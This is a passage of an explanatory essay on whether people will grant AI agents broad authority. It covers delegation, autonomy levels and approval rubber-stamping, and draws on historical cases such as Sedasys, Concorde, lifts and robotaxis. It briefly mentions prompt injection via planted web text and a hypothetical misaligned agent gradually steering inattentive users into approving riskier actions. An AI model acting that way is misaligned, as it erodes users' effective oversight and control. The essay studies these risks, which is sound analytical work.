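# Will people give autonomous AI agents broad authority, and what does the answer mean for AI risk?

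## What it means to give an AI agent authority

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal by taking actions over many steps, whereas a chatbot only answers questions. Most current agents combine a large language model with tools such as a web browser, a file system or an email account. Companies sell agents that shop online, write software, update customer records and answer mail. The effects of agents depend on both what they can do and what people permit them to do. Many forecasts of rapid economic change, and many accounts of how AI could cause a catastrophe, assume that once capable agents exist, people will let them act widely and with little checking. That assumption may be right, but settling it requires evidence about how people behave, not only about what models can do.

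An agent's authority is what it may do without a person approving each step. Broad authority covers many kinds of action, lasts over time and includes actions that are costly or hard to undo. Delegation means giving authority over a task or decision to someone or something else. *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, by Cheong, Hua and colleagues, contrasts AI agents with software such as spreadsheets, where the user specifies each operation. An AI agent's user specifies a goal, such as a flight home in time for a daughter's recital, and the agent chooses how to achieve it. Under United States agency law, a person who appoints a human agent, such as a lawyer, broker or employee, bears the consequences of what the agent does within its authority, including mistakes. In return, the human agent owes duties of loyalty, disclosure, care and obedience. Cheong and colleagues argue that AI agents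 cannot fulfil those duties, so a person who delegates to one lacks a protection that a lawyer's or broker's client has.

### One inbox, three assistants

AI agents can have very different amounts of authority over the same task, such as handling email. One assistant reads a thread and drafts a reply, which the user sends. Another sends the message itself once the user approves it. A third manages the whole inbox.

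Claude, Anthropic's AI model, can fill at least the first two roles through its Gmail connector. Engadget's *How to let Claude send emails for you* (2026) explains that, by default, Claude asks before it sends, replies to or forwards an email. Users can change the setting for individual tools to "Always allow" or "Block". Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors* also describes an Auto mode, in which Claude can send mail without asking unless an automated check flags the action as risky or the user's organisation requires approval. The guide warns that the check can miss risky actions. A separate Anthropic guide calls the connector read-only, which conflicts with both sources.

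An assistant that runs the whole inbox goes a step beyond Auto mode, because nobody has to start it. Businesses can already buy software that works this way. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) documented 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025. On six business platforms, including Microsoft Copilot Studio and IBM watsonx, it found agents that start when an event occurs, such as an email arriving, and carry out the task with no human involvement.

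Suppose the reply quotes a wrong price. The user of the drafting assistant can correct it before anyone else sees it. The user who approves each message will catch it only by reading carefully. The owner of the self-running inbox may hear about it from the customer.

### From feasible to hard to withdraw

Discussions of AI agents often run together five stages. For the email assistant they look like this:

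- Feasible: the technology can do the task. A model can write a sensible reply and operate Gmail's send function.
- Offered: a company releases it as a product. Anthropic adds sending to the connector.
- Adopted: a person or organisation decides to use it. A user connects a Gmail account.
- Given authority: the adopter lets it act without approving each step. The user switches sending to "Always allow".
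- Hard to withdraw: stopping would cost more than the adopter is willing to pay. A firm has let go the staff who used to answer the mail, and nobody left knows the customers.

Adoption is the decision of one person or organisation to use a technology, and diffusion is the spread of adoption through a society over time. A forecaster can therefore learn from a diffusion figure how many offices have an email agent, but not what those agents are allowed to send.

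People often treat evidence about an early stage of adoption as evidence about a later one. Staufer and colleagues cite a McKinsey survey of 1,993 companies from the summer of 2025, in which 62% of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with AI agents. But a company can experiment for a year without letting an agent do anything unsupervised. Offering a feature also doesn't mean users will welcome it. TechRadar's *I would rather use my own head than to let Claude reply* reported divided reactions among Google Workspace users when the sending feature appeared in August 2026.

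A firm can also come to depend on an agent before giving it authority. For example, clerks may still approve every message the agent writes, but the firm may no longer employ enough clerks to write the messages without it. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from a Singapore government agency, treats the loss of employees' working skills as a threat to business continuity for a similar reason.

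### The dimensions of authority

Two agents can both act "autonomously" and hold very different amounts of authority. IMDA separates an agent's action-space, the actions that its tools and permissions allow, from its autonomy, the degree to which it decides for itself how to reach a goal. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) makes a similar distinction with two example agents. One can use only a calculator but may run in the background all day without supervision. The other has many tools but may stop to ask its user for feedback before it goes on, so neither has broad authority.

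The task matters as well. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) lists criticality, duration and reversibility among the properties that should govern how a task is handed over. It classifies drafting an email as reversible, but sending an external email as irreversible, along with executing a financial trade and deleting a database.

Six questions cover most of what a reader needs to know about a given product:

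- Range of actions: which systems can the agent reach, and can it change things there or only read them?
- Need for approval: which actions wait for a person?
- Duration: does the permission end with the task, or does it stand until someone cancels it?
- Size of the possible loss: what is the worst that a mistake, or an outsider who hijacks the agent, could do?
- Reversibility: can anyone undo the action afterwards, and at what cost?
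- Ease of revoking: how quickly can a person stop the agent in the middle of a task, and how easily can they take the permission away for good?

A single rule can affect several of these at once. IMDA gives the example of an agent that needs approval only for payments above a set amount, which caps the loss on any one unapproved payment without changing the range of actions the agent can take. A user can easily revoke the Gmail connector's access by disconnecting it from Claude's settings or from the Google account, but this does not recall mail it has already sent.

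The table applies the six questions to three products that Staufer and colleagues studied closely: OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, Perplexity's Comet browser and HubSpot's Breeze, which businesses use to build agents for their own workflows. It describes the products as of 31 December 2025. The entries on duration, possible loss and reversibility are inferences from how each product works and what it can access.

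| | ChatGPT Agent | Perplexity Comet | HubSpot Breeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range of actions | Websites, through a virtual browser; a terminal with limited network access | Web pages and connected services, through the browser | Mainly internal databases and business tools |
| Need for approval | For sensitive steps such as checkout | None once the task has begun | On by default at set-up, but agents that start automatically can run without it |
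| Duration | One task | One task | Standing; each triggering event starts a new run |
| Possible loss | Money spent, or data exposed, on the sites it uses | Private data from connected services | Damage to company records |
| Reversibility | Low for purchases, which need approval | Low for messages and leaked data | Moderate, if the company keeps backups |
| Ease of revoking | User can watch critical actions live | Hard to interrupt before the task ends | No documented stop control |

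The agents rank differently depending on which aspect of authority is compared. Comet had the weakest approval requirement and a wide reach, but each permission lasted only as long as one request. Breeze could hold a permission indefinitely, though its reach was much narrower. The possible loss from Comet also depended on outsiders. In 2025, security researchers showed that the agent could treat text planted on a web page as a command, a technique called prompt injection.

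### Five levels of autonomy

The best-known scale for the approval question comes from Feng and colleagues, who define an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its designers meant it to operate without user involvement. They name each of their five levels after the user's role. To show that the levels do not depend on ability, they give the agent the same model, tools, computer and request at every level. The request is for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

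- Level 1, the user as operator: the user plans the research and opens the sources. The agent suggests search terms, summarises a report when asked and completes lines of code.
- Level 2, the user as collaborator: the agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the work. The user can take over any part of the agent's share.
- Level 3, the user as consultant: the agent plans and does the work, and asks the user which literature deserves a deeper look. The user can comment, pause the agent and request changes, but cannot take control.
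- Level 4, the user as approver: the agent turns to the user only when it needs a password, meets an obstacle it cannot get around or reaches an action that requires sign-off.
- Level 5, the user as observer: the agent delivers a finished report with its own data analysis. The user can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch, and can do nothing else.

One model thus supports all five arrangements, and Feng and colleagues conclude that an agent's autonomy is a design choice made by its developers. Commercial products support this conclusion. Staufer and colleagues place ordinary chat at level 1 and "deep research" functions at levels 3 to 5, sometimes within the same product. They put ChatGPT Agent at levels 2 to 4 and Comet at levels 4 to 5. Breeze is at levels 1 to 3 while a business is designing an agent and at level 5 once that agent runs on automatic triggers.

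An agent can be rated at a high level without having broad authority, because the scale does not measure the range of tasks it may do, how much loss it could cause, or whether its actions can be reversed. This explains an apparent contradiction in the literature. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of competing scales, states that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation, while Staufer and colleagues find level 5 products on sale. One of the scales in the survey reserves "full autonomy" for a system that can perform all tasks without oversight or control, whereas a level 5 agent in a sales department may perform only one task.

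Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, rank agents by what the model controls inside the software. Their scale runs from a model with no influence on what the program does next to a model that writes and executes new code. A coding agent that writes its own programs but needs a programmer's approval to run them could rank near the top of this scale and much lower on the one based on user roles. Mitchell and colleagues argue that risks to people grow with the control that users cede. It therefore matters whether a user who still has to approve each step has kept any control.

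### Nominal and effective control

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* compares a level 5 agent that earns money on its own with a level 4 agent that needs a person's approval to do so. A safety test might rate the level 5 agent as more dangerous, but the two carry similar risks if the person just clicks "approve". That person has nominal control, the formal right to decide, but not effective control, which is actual influence over the decision.

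Economists worked out this distinction for companies long before AI agents existed. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call the right to decide "formal authority" and effective control over decisions "real authority". In their model a manager and a subordinate must choose among projects that look identical until someone investigates them. The manager learns the true payoffs with probability *E* and the subordinate with probability *e*, and each can raise that probability by spending more effort. An informed manager picks her own favourite project, worth *B* to her. An uninformed manager accepts whatever an informed subordinate proposes, which is worth *αB* to her on average, where *α* lies between 0 and 1 and measures how far their interests agree. Her expected payoff, after subtracting the cost *g(E)* of informing herself, is

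*EB + (1 − E)eαB − g(E)*

The middle term covers cases where a manager approves her subordinate's choice without knowing enough to judge it. Suppose she is informed 10% of the time and her subordinate, independently, 90% of the time. Her own choice then prevails in 10% of cases, the subordinate's in 81%, and in the remaining 9% neither knows enough to act. She holds formal authority in all of these cases.

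An uninformed manager has good reason to sign the proposal, because some of the projects would be disastrous and she would probably do worse by overriding it. Aghion and Tirole also find that a subordinate with more real authority shows more initiative, which gives a manager a reason to accept some loss of control. Managers defer to subordinates even more when they are overloaded or decisions are urgent, and a person who supervises several fast-working agents is likely to face both conditions.

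However, rubber-stamping makes sense for a manager only while *α*, the overlap between the subordinate's interests and the manager's, is high enough. A misaligned AI system, one that pursues aims its developers or users did not intend, may not meet this condition, without the user knowing. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* raises the possibility that such a system could gradually lead an inattentive user to approve increasingly risky actions.

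Approval rates alone cannot show who has effective control. Anthropic reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, an announcement about its coding agent, that users approve 97% of permission prompts, and it suggests that review can become habitual. But careful reviewers would also approve 97% of prompts if 97% of the proposed commands were harmless, and Anthropic was arguing for fewer prompts when it published the number. IMDA recommends that organisations also track how often reviewers override an agent and how long they take to respond. Response times can reveal approvals given without reading, such as a ten-page plan approved in two seconds.

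### Delegation as a step in a threat model

A threat model is a step-by-step account of how a harm could come about, including what people must do for it to happen. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an early OpenAI white paper (Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues), gives a simple example. A user outside Japan asks an assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The assistant buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund. This could happen only if the developer built an unreliable model, the company running the product let it buy things without explicit approval, the user gave it purchasing authority, and the airline accepted the order without confirming that a human wanted it.

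Some threat models for much larger harms also include a step in which people give agents broad authority. A scenario that requires this step can be no more likely than the step itself. If there is a 20% chance that people will grant the necessary authority, the scenario's probability cannot exceed 20%, however capable the agents become. Public reluctance to delegate would do much less to prevent scenarios in which an agent obtains access nobody granted or a person deliberately uses an agent to do harm.

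## Technologies that worked but were not wanted or trusted

Many earlier inventions worked as their makers promised but still failed to spread. Some attracted few buyers, while regulators, professions or protesters obstructed others. The reason for the failure matters for AI agents, because a lower price may win over buyers who found a product too expensive but may not persuade a regulator who banned it to protect third parties.

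The five cases in the table differ in who held the veto, meaning the power to stop the technology whatever others wanted.

| Technology | Who held the veto | Valuable and refused, or not worth its price? |
|---|---|---|
| Picturephone, 1970s | Buyers | Not worth its price |
| Concorde, 1976–2003 | The US regulator over land, airlines elsewhere | Not worth its price to most airlines; refused over land because of noise |
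| Sedasys, 2013–2016 | Anaesthetists and the US regulator, then hospitals | Promising in its intended role, not worth its price in the role it was left with |
| New nuclear plants in the United States, since the 1970s | The public, through regulation, then utilities | Valuable and refused, but high costs had other causes too |
| Genetically modified crops in Europe, since the late 1990s | The public, through governments and shops | Valuable to farmers and refused |

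### The Picturephone

AT&T, which ran most of the US telephone network, exhibited a working video telephone at the New York World's Fair in 1964. In 1970 it launched a version for offices and homes in Pittsburgh. Invention & Technology's *Sometimes A Dumb Notion* recounts that company officials predicted 100,000 subscribers nationwide by 1975, a million by 1980 and three million by the mid-1980s. A year after the launch, Pittsburgh had 33 sets. By July 1974 it had five, according to an AT&T account quoted in BizTech Magazine (2017). Development had cost about $500 million.

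Picturephone service was expensive and limited. NYU Poly Archives' *The Picturephone Mod II* gives the price as $160 a month plus per-minute charges. The black-and-white screen was about five inches square. AT&T offered no long-distance video calls, so at the end of the first year a Pittsburgh subscriber could call only 32 other sets.

AT&T's account attributes the Picturephone's failure to its cost. In *Anatomy of a failure* (1992), Noll, a former AT&T manager, argued that neither cost nor technology had much to do with it, because seeing the other person added little to a telephone call and made some calls worse. NYU Poly Archives' *The PicturePhone* describes an informal poll that Noll took at lectures. Some people raised a hand when asked whether they would like to see the person they were calling, but very few wanted to be seen, and a number would have paid extra not to have video.

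In *Prospects for video telephony*, Kraut and Fish (1995) replied that Noll overstated the failure. They pointed to field trials in which people kept using video phones, and they expected routine social calls to become the main use at home. AT&T's next product, a colour videophone launched in 1992 for $1,499, did not support their view. The company cut the price by $500 the following year and gave up by 1995, as Digital Trends reports.

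Video calling is now common, on phones and laptops that people mostly bought for other reasons. Many people wanted video calls once they cost almost nothing extra and nearly everyone could receive them, which counts against Noll's view that cost hardly mattered. Tastes may also have changed, but the failure in Pittsburgh is weak evidence of a lasting dislike, since it shows that few customers would pay $160 a month for a small picture and a few dozen people to call.

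### Concorde

Concorde, a British-French airliner, carried passengers at about twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003. Only 14 entered airline service, all with British Airways and Air France.

The US Federal Aviation Administration banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973. An aircraft flying faster than sound produces a shock wave that people on the ground hear as a boom, and *U.S. Paves Way for Supersonic Flight Over Land* (Maharishi, 2026) traces the ban to opinion surveys in which people objected to the noise. Concorde could still cross the Atlantic at full speed, but the ban ruled out supersonic service between New York and Los Angeles.

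The ban was only part of the reason Concorde sold poorly. Pan Am and TWA gave up their options to buy it in January 1973, before the ban took effect. The aircraft had about 100 seats and burned several times as much fuel per passenger as a jumbo jet, and oil prices rose sharply later that year. No other airline thought it worth buying, even for flights across the Atlantic.

People continued to object to the noise after Concorde stopped flying. Those under the flight path heard the boom and gained nothing from the flight, so cheaper tickets would not have changed their minds. The ban on supersonic flight over land came into question only when engineers began to reduce the noise. In June 2025 a presidential order directed the FAA to replace the ban, and a year later the agency published a proposed rule, *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (FAA, 2026), that would allow aircraft that meet a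 noise standard. *FAA Takes First Steps to Repeal Supersonic Flight Ban* (Daleo, 2026) gives mid-2027 as the deadline for the final noise standards.

### Sedasys

Sedasys is the closest of the five cases to an AI agent, because doctors gave it some authority over a patient's treatment. Johnson & Johnson designed the machine to sedate patients during routine gut examinations without an anaesthetist in the room. It delivered propofol, a fast-acting drug that can stop a patient's breathing if the dose is too high.

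The FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2013), the US medical regulator's record of its review, describes how Sedasys worked. A clinician entered a dose rate, and Sedasys calculated a starting dose from the patient's weight, delivered it over three minutes and then continued at the chosen rate. It monitored oxygen, breathing, heart rate and blood pressure, and it tested alertness by prompting the patient to squeeze a handset. If oxygen or breathing fell, it reduced or stopped the drug without waiting for approval. Only a clinician could raise the rate, with at least three minutes between increases, or restart the drug after a serious breathing alarm. Sedasys therefore had authority to act alone mainly in giving less of the drug, which was safer than giving more.

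The evidence for the Sedasys sedation machine was good but incomplete. *Artificial Intelligence in Anesthesia*, a review of AI systems in the field, cites a randomised trial in which 5.8% of Sedasys patients and 8.7% of the comparison group had adverse events. The comparison patients received older sedatives, which a nurse usually gives under a doctor's direction. The trial did not compare Sedasys with an anaesthetist giving propofol, although replacing anaesthetists was the main way the machine could save money.

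Approval of Sedasys took years. An expert panel voted 8–2 in favour in May 2009, but the FDA refused the application, and Johnson & Johnson appealed (Pink Sheet, *J&J Appeals FDA "Not-Approvable" Letter For Sedasys Sedation System*). The American Society of Anesthesiologists supported the refusal. Its concerns included a lack of safety data and the machine's inability to manage a patient who lost consciousness (Becker's Hospital Review, *ASA Responds to FDA's Rejection of Johnson & Johnson's Computer-Assisted Anesthesia Device*).

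The FDA approved Sedasys in May 2013 to give healthy adults no more than moderate sedation during either of two procedures. Johnson & Johnson's *FDA Grants Premarket Approval (PMA) For The SEDASYS® System* (2013) estimated that 15 million people in the United States were candidates for those procedures. The company said it would offer the machine only to facilities where an anaesthesia professional was immediately available.

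These limits undermined the financial case for Sedasys. *Understanding Unsuccessful Innovation*, a working paper from the US National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, puts the cost per procedure at $600 to $2,000 for an anaesthetist and about $150 for Sedasys. A hospital could therefore save at least $450 each time it did without the anaesthetist. But it still needed anaesthetists for harder cases, and had to keep one close by even for the easy ones.

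Doctors also had practical complaints. *Recent advances in intravenous anesthesia and anesthetics* (Mahmoud and Mason, 2018) says that the dosing schedule was too slow for busy clinics and that moderate sedation satisfied neither patients nor staff. Only a handful of hospitals bought the machine, and Johnson & Johnson withdrew it in March 2016. A spokesperson said the company wanted to concentrate on other devices, according to AORN's *Ethicon Pulling Sedasys Anesthesia System*.

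The working paper classifies Sedasys as a failure of market demand. Hospitals did decline to buy it, but that classification obscures why demand was weak. *Case study*, a summary of the same case by the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, lists anaesthetists' opposition as a cause and explains that the company limited the machine's control over dosing to win approval. Anaesthetists stood to lose income, so their objections call for some caution, but they had a serious point. The FDA's list of possible harms includes excessive sedation, stopped breathing and death. Sedasys was not banned, but its permitted role was too narrow for the machine to pay for itself.

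### Nuclear power in the United States

US utilities ordered many nuclear reactors in the 1960s and early 1970s, then cancelled many of them and almost stopped ordering more. The research group AI Impacts attributes the change mainly to public opposition and the regulation that followed. Its paper *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* estimates that safety oversight raised the cost of building a US plant tenfold.

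Restrictions can also keep a technology expensive by preventing its builders from learning. Early reactors became cheaper as companies built more of them, and each doubling of total capacity cut the cost per kilowatt by a roughly constant fraction. If *C* is the cost per kilowatt and *Q* is the total capacity built so far, the pattern is

*C = aQ^(−b)*

where *a* and *b* are constants, so that each doubling multiplies the cost by *2^(−b)*. Suppose a doubling cuts costs by 20%. The industry would need about ten doublings, or a thousandfold expansion, to cancel out a tenfold cost increase. From around 1970, AI Impacts argues, opposition both raised costs directly and reduced the number of plants from which builders could learn.

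Utilities faced other pressures besides regulation. Electricity demand grew more slowly after the oil shock of 1973, and high interest rates raised the cost of projects that took many years to build. Utilities had already cancelled dozens of reactors before the accident at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, frightened the public in March 1979. The tenfold estimate attributes little to these other causes, so it is probably best read as a rough upper limit on the effect of regulation.

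Opposition to nuclear power was much more effective at preventing new plants than at closing existing ones, and reactors still produce nearly a fifth of US electricity. Closing a working plant means replacing its output immediately, whereas a utility that cancels a planned one can keep burning coal or gas. Much of the resulting harm falls on people who breathe the polluted air. A utility would not have been paid the full value of preventing that harm, so it had less reason to fight for a nuclear plant.

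### Genetically modified crops

Farmers in the United States began planting genetically modified (GM) soybeans and maize on a large scale in 1996. The varieties tolerated weedkiller or resisted insects. More than 90% of US soybeans, maize and cotton are now GM, and farmers in Brazil, Argentina and Canada also grow GM crops widely.

The first GM soybeans arrived in Europe in 1996, the year the British government acknowledged a probable link between mad cow disease and a fatal human illness. Many shoppers distrusted official assurances about food. Campaigners opposed the crops, supermarkets removed GM ingredients from their own-brand products, and the European Union approved no new GM crops between 1998 and 2004. A 2015 law let member states ban the cultivation of GM crops that the EU had approved, and more than half did. European farmers grow only one GM crop commercially, an insect-resistant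 maize, mostly in Spain.

Major scientific reviews have not found approved GM foods riskier to eat than conventional ones. But the early crops mainly helped farmers and seed companies. They gave shoppers no obvious gain in taste or price, and conventional food was still on sale, so shoppers lost very little by refusing them. Some European farmers would have planted GM crops, as the Spanish maize growers did, but could not make the final decision.

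The refusal mostly did not extend to animal feed. Europe imports millions of tonnes of soy each year to feed livestock, and most of it is GM. A shopper who avoids GM ingredients may still buy a chicken raised on GM feed, usually without knowing it. Public opposition was strong where people could see the technology, in fields and on ingredient labels, but weak further up the supply chain.

### The AI Impacts project on resisted temptations

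AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* has tried to systematically collect cases in which people could expect to gain substantial value from a technology but did not pursue it because of concerns about harms that would not directly affect them. This definition excludes the Picturephone, because its potential buyers were thinking of their own money and comfort. Nuclear power fits the definition better. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists GM crops as a plausible case that the group has not investigated.

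The group's researcher Jeffrey Heninger completed three case studies:

- Geoengineering: particles in the upper atmosphere could reflect sunlight and cool the planet. AI Impacts puts the benefit at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century and the cost at $1 billion to $10 billion a year. Opposition from scientists and environmental groups has blocked the experiments that would have to come first.
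- Nuclear power: AI Impacts estimates that countries which restricted it gave up billions of dollars and thousands of lives a year. Heninger's study covers bans, such as Italy's, as well as costly regulation in the United States.
- Human challenge trials: researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine quickly. Such trials might have brought forward COVID-19 vaccines by more than a month, but the first one took place only after regulators had approved several vaccines. Ethics boards, which must approve medical research, rarely allow the method.

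AI Impacts concludes that social norms can restrain a valuable technology, especially when enforceable rules support them. A drug company that infected volunteers without permission would risk being fined and losing its standing in medicine. Scientists have particular influence early on. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering research in 2006, papers on the subject increased more than twentyfold in two years. Disasters shape opinion for decades, and norms vary by place, which helps explain why France built many reactors and Italy banned them.

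Regulators and ethics boards also have an incentive to refuse approval, even when the expected benefits are large. They take the blame when they approve something harmful, but they get little credit for approving something useful and rarely answer for the benefits lost when they refuse.

The estimates of forgone value are rough. No one has shown that geoengineering would deliver trillions of dollars in benefits, partly because experiments have met opposition. AI Impacts also acknowledges that it is unclear who could have captured the value. An earlier vaccine would have saved many lives but might not have earned its maker much more money. The incentive to develop these technologies may therefore have been closer to $10 billion than to $1 trillion, and the group calls this its biggest reason for doubting that the cases show strong resistance. It expects companies to capture the value from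 AI more easily, which would make AI harder to resist than nuclear power or geoengineering.

### Why these cases give no base rate

The number of such cases does not show what share of useful technologies people refuse, because the total number offered is unknown. Suppose a researcher finds 20 valuable technologies that people refused. The refusal rate would be 50% if 40 comparable technologies had been on offer, but 1% if there had been 2,000.

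AI Impacts found its candidates by brainstorming, asking other people and searching the literature, and then chose promising ones to investigate. This is a sensible way to learn how refusal works, but it favours cases that someone remembers. *Understanding Unsuccessful Innovation* has a similar limitation, because its 19 failures come mainly from press coverage. It warns that its percentages do not apply beyond those 19. The study also included only products that had already been launched, so it could not count any that a regulator blocked beforehand. Its finding that only one of the 19 failed chiefly because of regulatory restrictions therefore does not show that regulators rarely stop products.

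Matthijs Maas argues in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) that abandoned technologies tend to be forgotten, while dangerous ones that were built are remembered. For example, states began or considered roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes, and most ended without a weapon. People may also conclude later that an abandoned project could never have worked, even if its sponsors gave it up because of the risk. Both errors would make deliberate restraint look rarer than it was, although a list of only famous refusals would make it look more common than it was.

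The count also depends on when it is made. A researcher would have recorded video calling as a failure in 1995 and a success in 2020. Supersonic flight over the United States may soon go from failure to success too. Statisticians call such observations censored, because the study ends before the final outcome is known. Any refusal that still holds today could turn out to be a delay, as resistance to automation has in many past cases.

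### When refusal lasted

Six conditions recur in the cases where people refused a technology for decades or until the product disappeared. Five hand-picked technologies cannot show how much each condition matters, but each condition raises a question that could be answered with evidence about AI agents.

- Someone other than the buyer could refuse. The FAA and European governments could stop a sale or a use that both buyer and seller wanted. Buyers alone rejected the Picturephone, and they accepted video calls once these became cheap and convenient. Which actions by an AI agent need the consent of a regulator, a professional body, an insurer or the other party to a transaction?
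- The people exposed to the harm gained little. Residents under a supersonic flight path got the noise without the faster journey. When an agent makes a mistake, does the loss fall on the person who gave it authority, or on others who can object?
- A tolerable substitute was available. Airlines had slower jets, hospitals had anaesthetists, and shoppers had conventional food. Can an organisation that withholds authority from agents still get the work done, and how much more does it pay than a competitor that grants it?
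- Outsiders could detect the use. A reactor or a sonic boom is hard to hide, but GM animal feed passed largely unnoticed. Can a customer or inspector tell whether a person approved an agent's action?
- Limited use did not pay. Sedasys lost most of its savings when it could handle only easy cases with an anaesthetist nearby. Google Glass, a wearable computer, shows how a product can survive rejection by the general public. Some businesses banned it because people disliked being filmed without their consent, but Boeing found it useful for workers assembling aircraft wiring. Does an agent with narrow authority earn back its cost, and can its user widen that authority later by changing a setting?
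- Refusal held back the improvements that might have overcome it. Fewer reactors meant less experience in building them cheaply, and opposition to geoengineering experiments left its safety unproven. Video calling improved anyway, because people wanted better phones and faster internet connections for other purposes. Maas notes that long development with no profitable uses along the way helped past restraint, and that this feature is weaker or absent for AI. Can developers make agents more reliable through chat, coding and closely supervised work, even if most people refuse to give them broad authority?

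## Automation that people first resisted and later accepted

People have sometimes accepted automation they first refused. In lifts, taxis, stock exchanges and airliners, machines were given control that a trained person used to hold, and each time some passengers, workers or regulators objected. Acceptance took about a decade in share trading and several decades in lifts. It is still incomplete in taxis, and airliners still carry two pilots. Like the refusals, these are famous cases, so they cannot show how often people come to accept automation, but they are more useful for finding out what had to change first.

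### Lifts without operators

According to the usual account, the public took fifty years to trust driverless elevators that already worked. *Remembering When Driverless Elevators Drew Skepticism* (Henn, 2015), a radio report based on an interview with the historian Lee Gray, dates these elevators to about 1900. People walked in, saw no operator and walked back out to look for one. Driverless elevators became common only after 1950.

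Gray's own articles suggest that much of the delay came from the limits of early push-button lifts, which could not do an operator's job in a busy building. Inventors patented push-button lifts from 1886 onwards, but Elevator World's *The History of Operatorless Elevators* shows that some of them intended the lifts for private houses, where untrained people would work the controls. Gray explains in a later part of the series that a car answered only one call at a time and stopped level with the floor only if it travelled slowly. Passengers also had to open and close the doors themselves.

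In 1925 engineers at Otis, a leading lift maker, designed a system that stored calls from several floors and picked up everyone travelling in the same direction. One version needed no operator, but the version for large buildings kept an operator to press the floor buttons, work the doors and start the car. Its control panel still had seven switches and a handwheel, which Elevator World takes as a sign that the engineers were reluctant to remove the operator.

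Apartment blocks had light traffic, and their owners had a strong reason to save on wages. Otis estimated in 1927 that operators for two lifts running day and night cost about $4,000 a year. Some busier buildings installed "dual control", in which an operator drove the lift during rush hours and passengers used the buttons the rest of the time. The owner could return control to an operator by turning a switch.

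On 24 September 1945, about 15,000 lift operators, doormen, porters and maintenance workers went on strike in New York. According to Freeman (2021) in *Working Class New York*, more than 1.5 million people stayed at home or milled around the streets, and the economy lost an estimated $100 million. After five days the state governor pressed both sides to accept an arbitrator, whose terms favoured the strikers. Building owners had seen how much they depended on operators, and the settlement probably made operators more expensive to keep.

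According to Henn, building owners then demanded a change, and the lift industry set out to reassure passengers. Advertisements showed children pressing the buttons and a grandmother riding in the lift. Manufacturers added a red stop button, an emergency telephone and a recorded voice that told passengers what to do.

The machinery improved too. Otis' *Our history* dates the first high-speed lifts without operators, in an 11-storey office building in Dallas, to 1950. Time's *Goods & Services* reported the company's claim that a new electronic system made self-service practical in busy offices for the first time, and that installation cost only 2.5% more than for lifts with operators. If Otis was right, large office buildings had no full substitute for the operator until about 1950, so distrust can explain much less than fifty years of delay.

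Even some experts doubted operatorless lifts at that point. Joshua Shirley, a construction supervisor at Otis, thought they were impractical in busy offices, according to Elevator World's *1950s Innovations in Elevator Cab Design*. In a patent, he proposed moving the operators to a desk in the lobby, where they would watch the lifts on closed-circuit television and press the buttons remotely.

The switch to automatic lifts was quick once it began. New York had 35,000 lift operators in 1950 and 10,000 by late 1963, according to a union president quoted in Realtime 1960s' *Elevator Man Headed for Extinction* (1963). The Empire State Building was about to spend $2 million on 58 automatic lifts and dismiss 65 operators. Its managers expected to recover the money within five years, which implies a saving of at least $6,150 a year per operator. Some riders were still afraid, but of each other.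 Some young women would not board an empty lift in case a stranger joined them, and landlords responded by installing cameras.

Lifts are an extreme case. The economist James Bessen found that automation had eliminated only one of the 270 occupations in the 1950 US census, that of lift operator (summarised in World Economic Forum, *One. That's how many careers automation has eliminated*, 2017).

### Self-driving cars

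Surveys by AAA, the US motoring organisation, have found widespread fear of self-driving cars for a decade. In 2016, three in four drivers were afraid to ride in one (Automotive Fleet, *75% of U.S. Drivers Fear Self-Driving Cars*, 2016). The share was 78% in a survey that Fortune covered in March 2017, but *Most Drivers Remain Fearful of Autonomous Vehicles* (Automotive Fleet, 2019) gives 63% for 2017, followed by a rise to more than seven in ten. By 2025 it was about six in ten, and only 13% said they would trust a self-driving car (Puma, *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists*).

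Fear may have eased a little, but Zhang, Steinbach and colleagues (2026) found in *Trends in U.S. Drivers' Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* that drivers became less comfortable with the idea of robotaxis and private self-driving cars over those six years, though more comfortable with fully automated trains.

Over part of the same period, ridership at Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, grew from 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 to 500,000 a week in about ten US cities less than two years later (Oh, *Waymo's now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week*). Waymo's *2025 year in review* (2025) reports more than 14 million trips in 2025, over three times the previous year's total. Waymo aims to provide a million rides a week by the end of 2026, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year*.

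The surveys and the ridership figures are compatible because Waymo needs only a small minority of the public as customers. The United States has roughly 240 million licensed drivers, so 13% is about 30 million people. Half a million rides a week require at most half a million customers. Waymo could expand many times over without persuading anyone who is now afraid. Its growth shows that a technology can spread while most people distrust it, as long as they cannot stop it.

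Experience with automation may also increase trust in it. AAA's 2016 survey found that drivers whose cars had semi-autonomous features, such as automatic braking or lane-keeping, trusted those features much more than other drivers did. Some of these drivers probably chose the features because they already trusted them, so the comparison overstates the effect of experience.

Waymo has published an unusually detailed safety record. In September 2026 Waymo (2026) estimated that its cars had prevented 841 crashes with injuries over more than 270 million miles. The method compares its crash rate with a human benchmark for similar streets:

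*crashes prevented = (h − w) × M*

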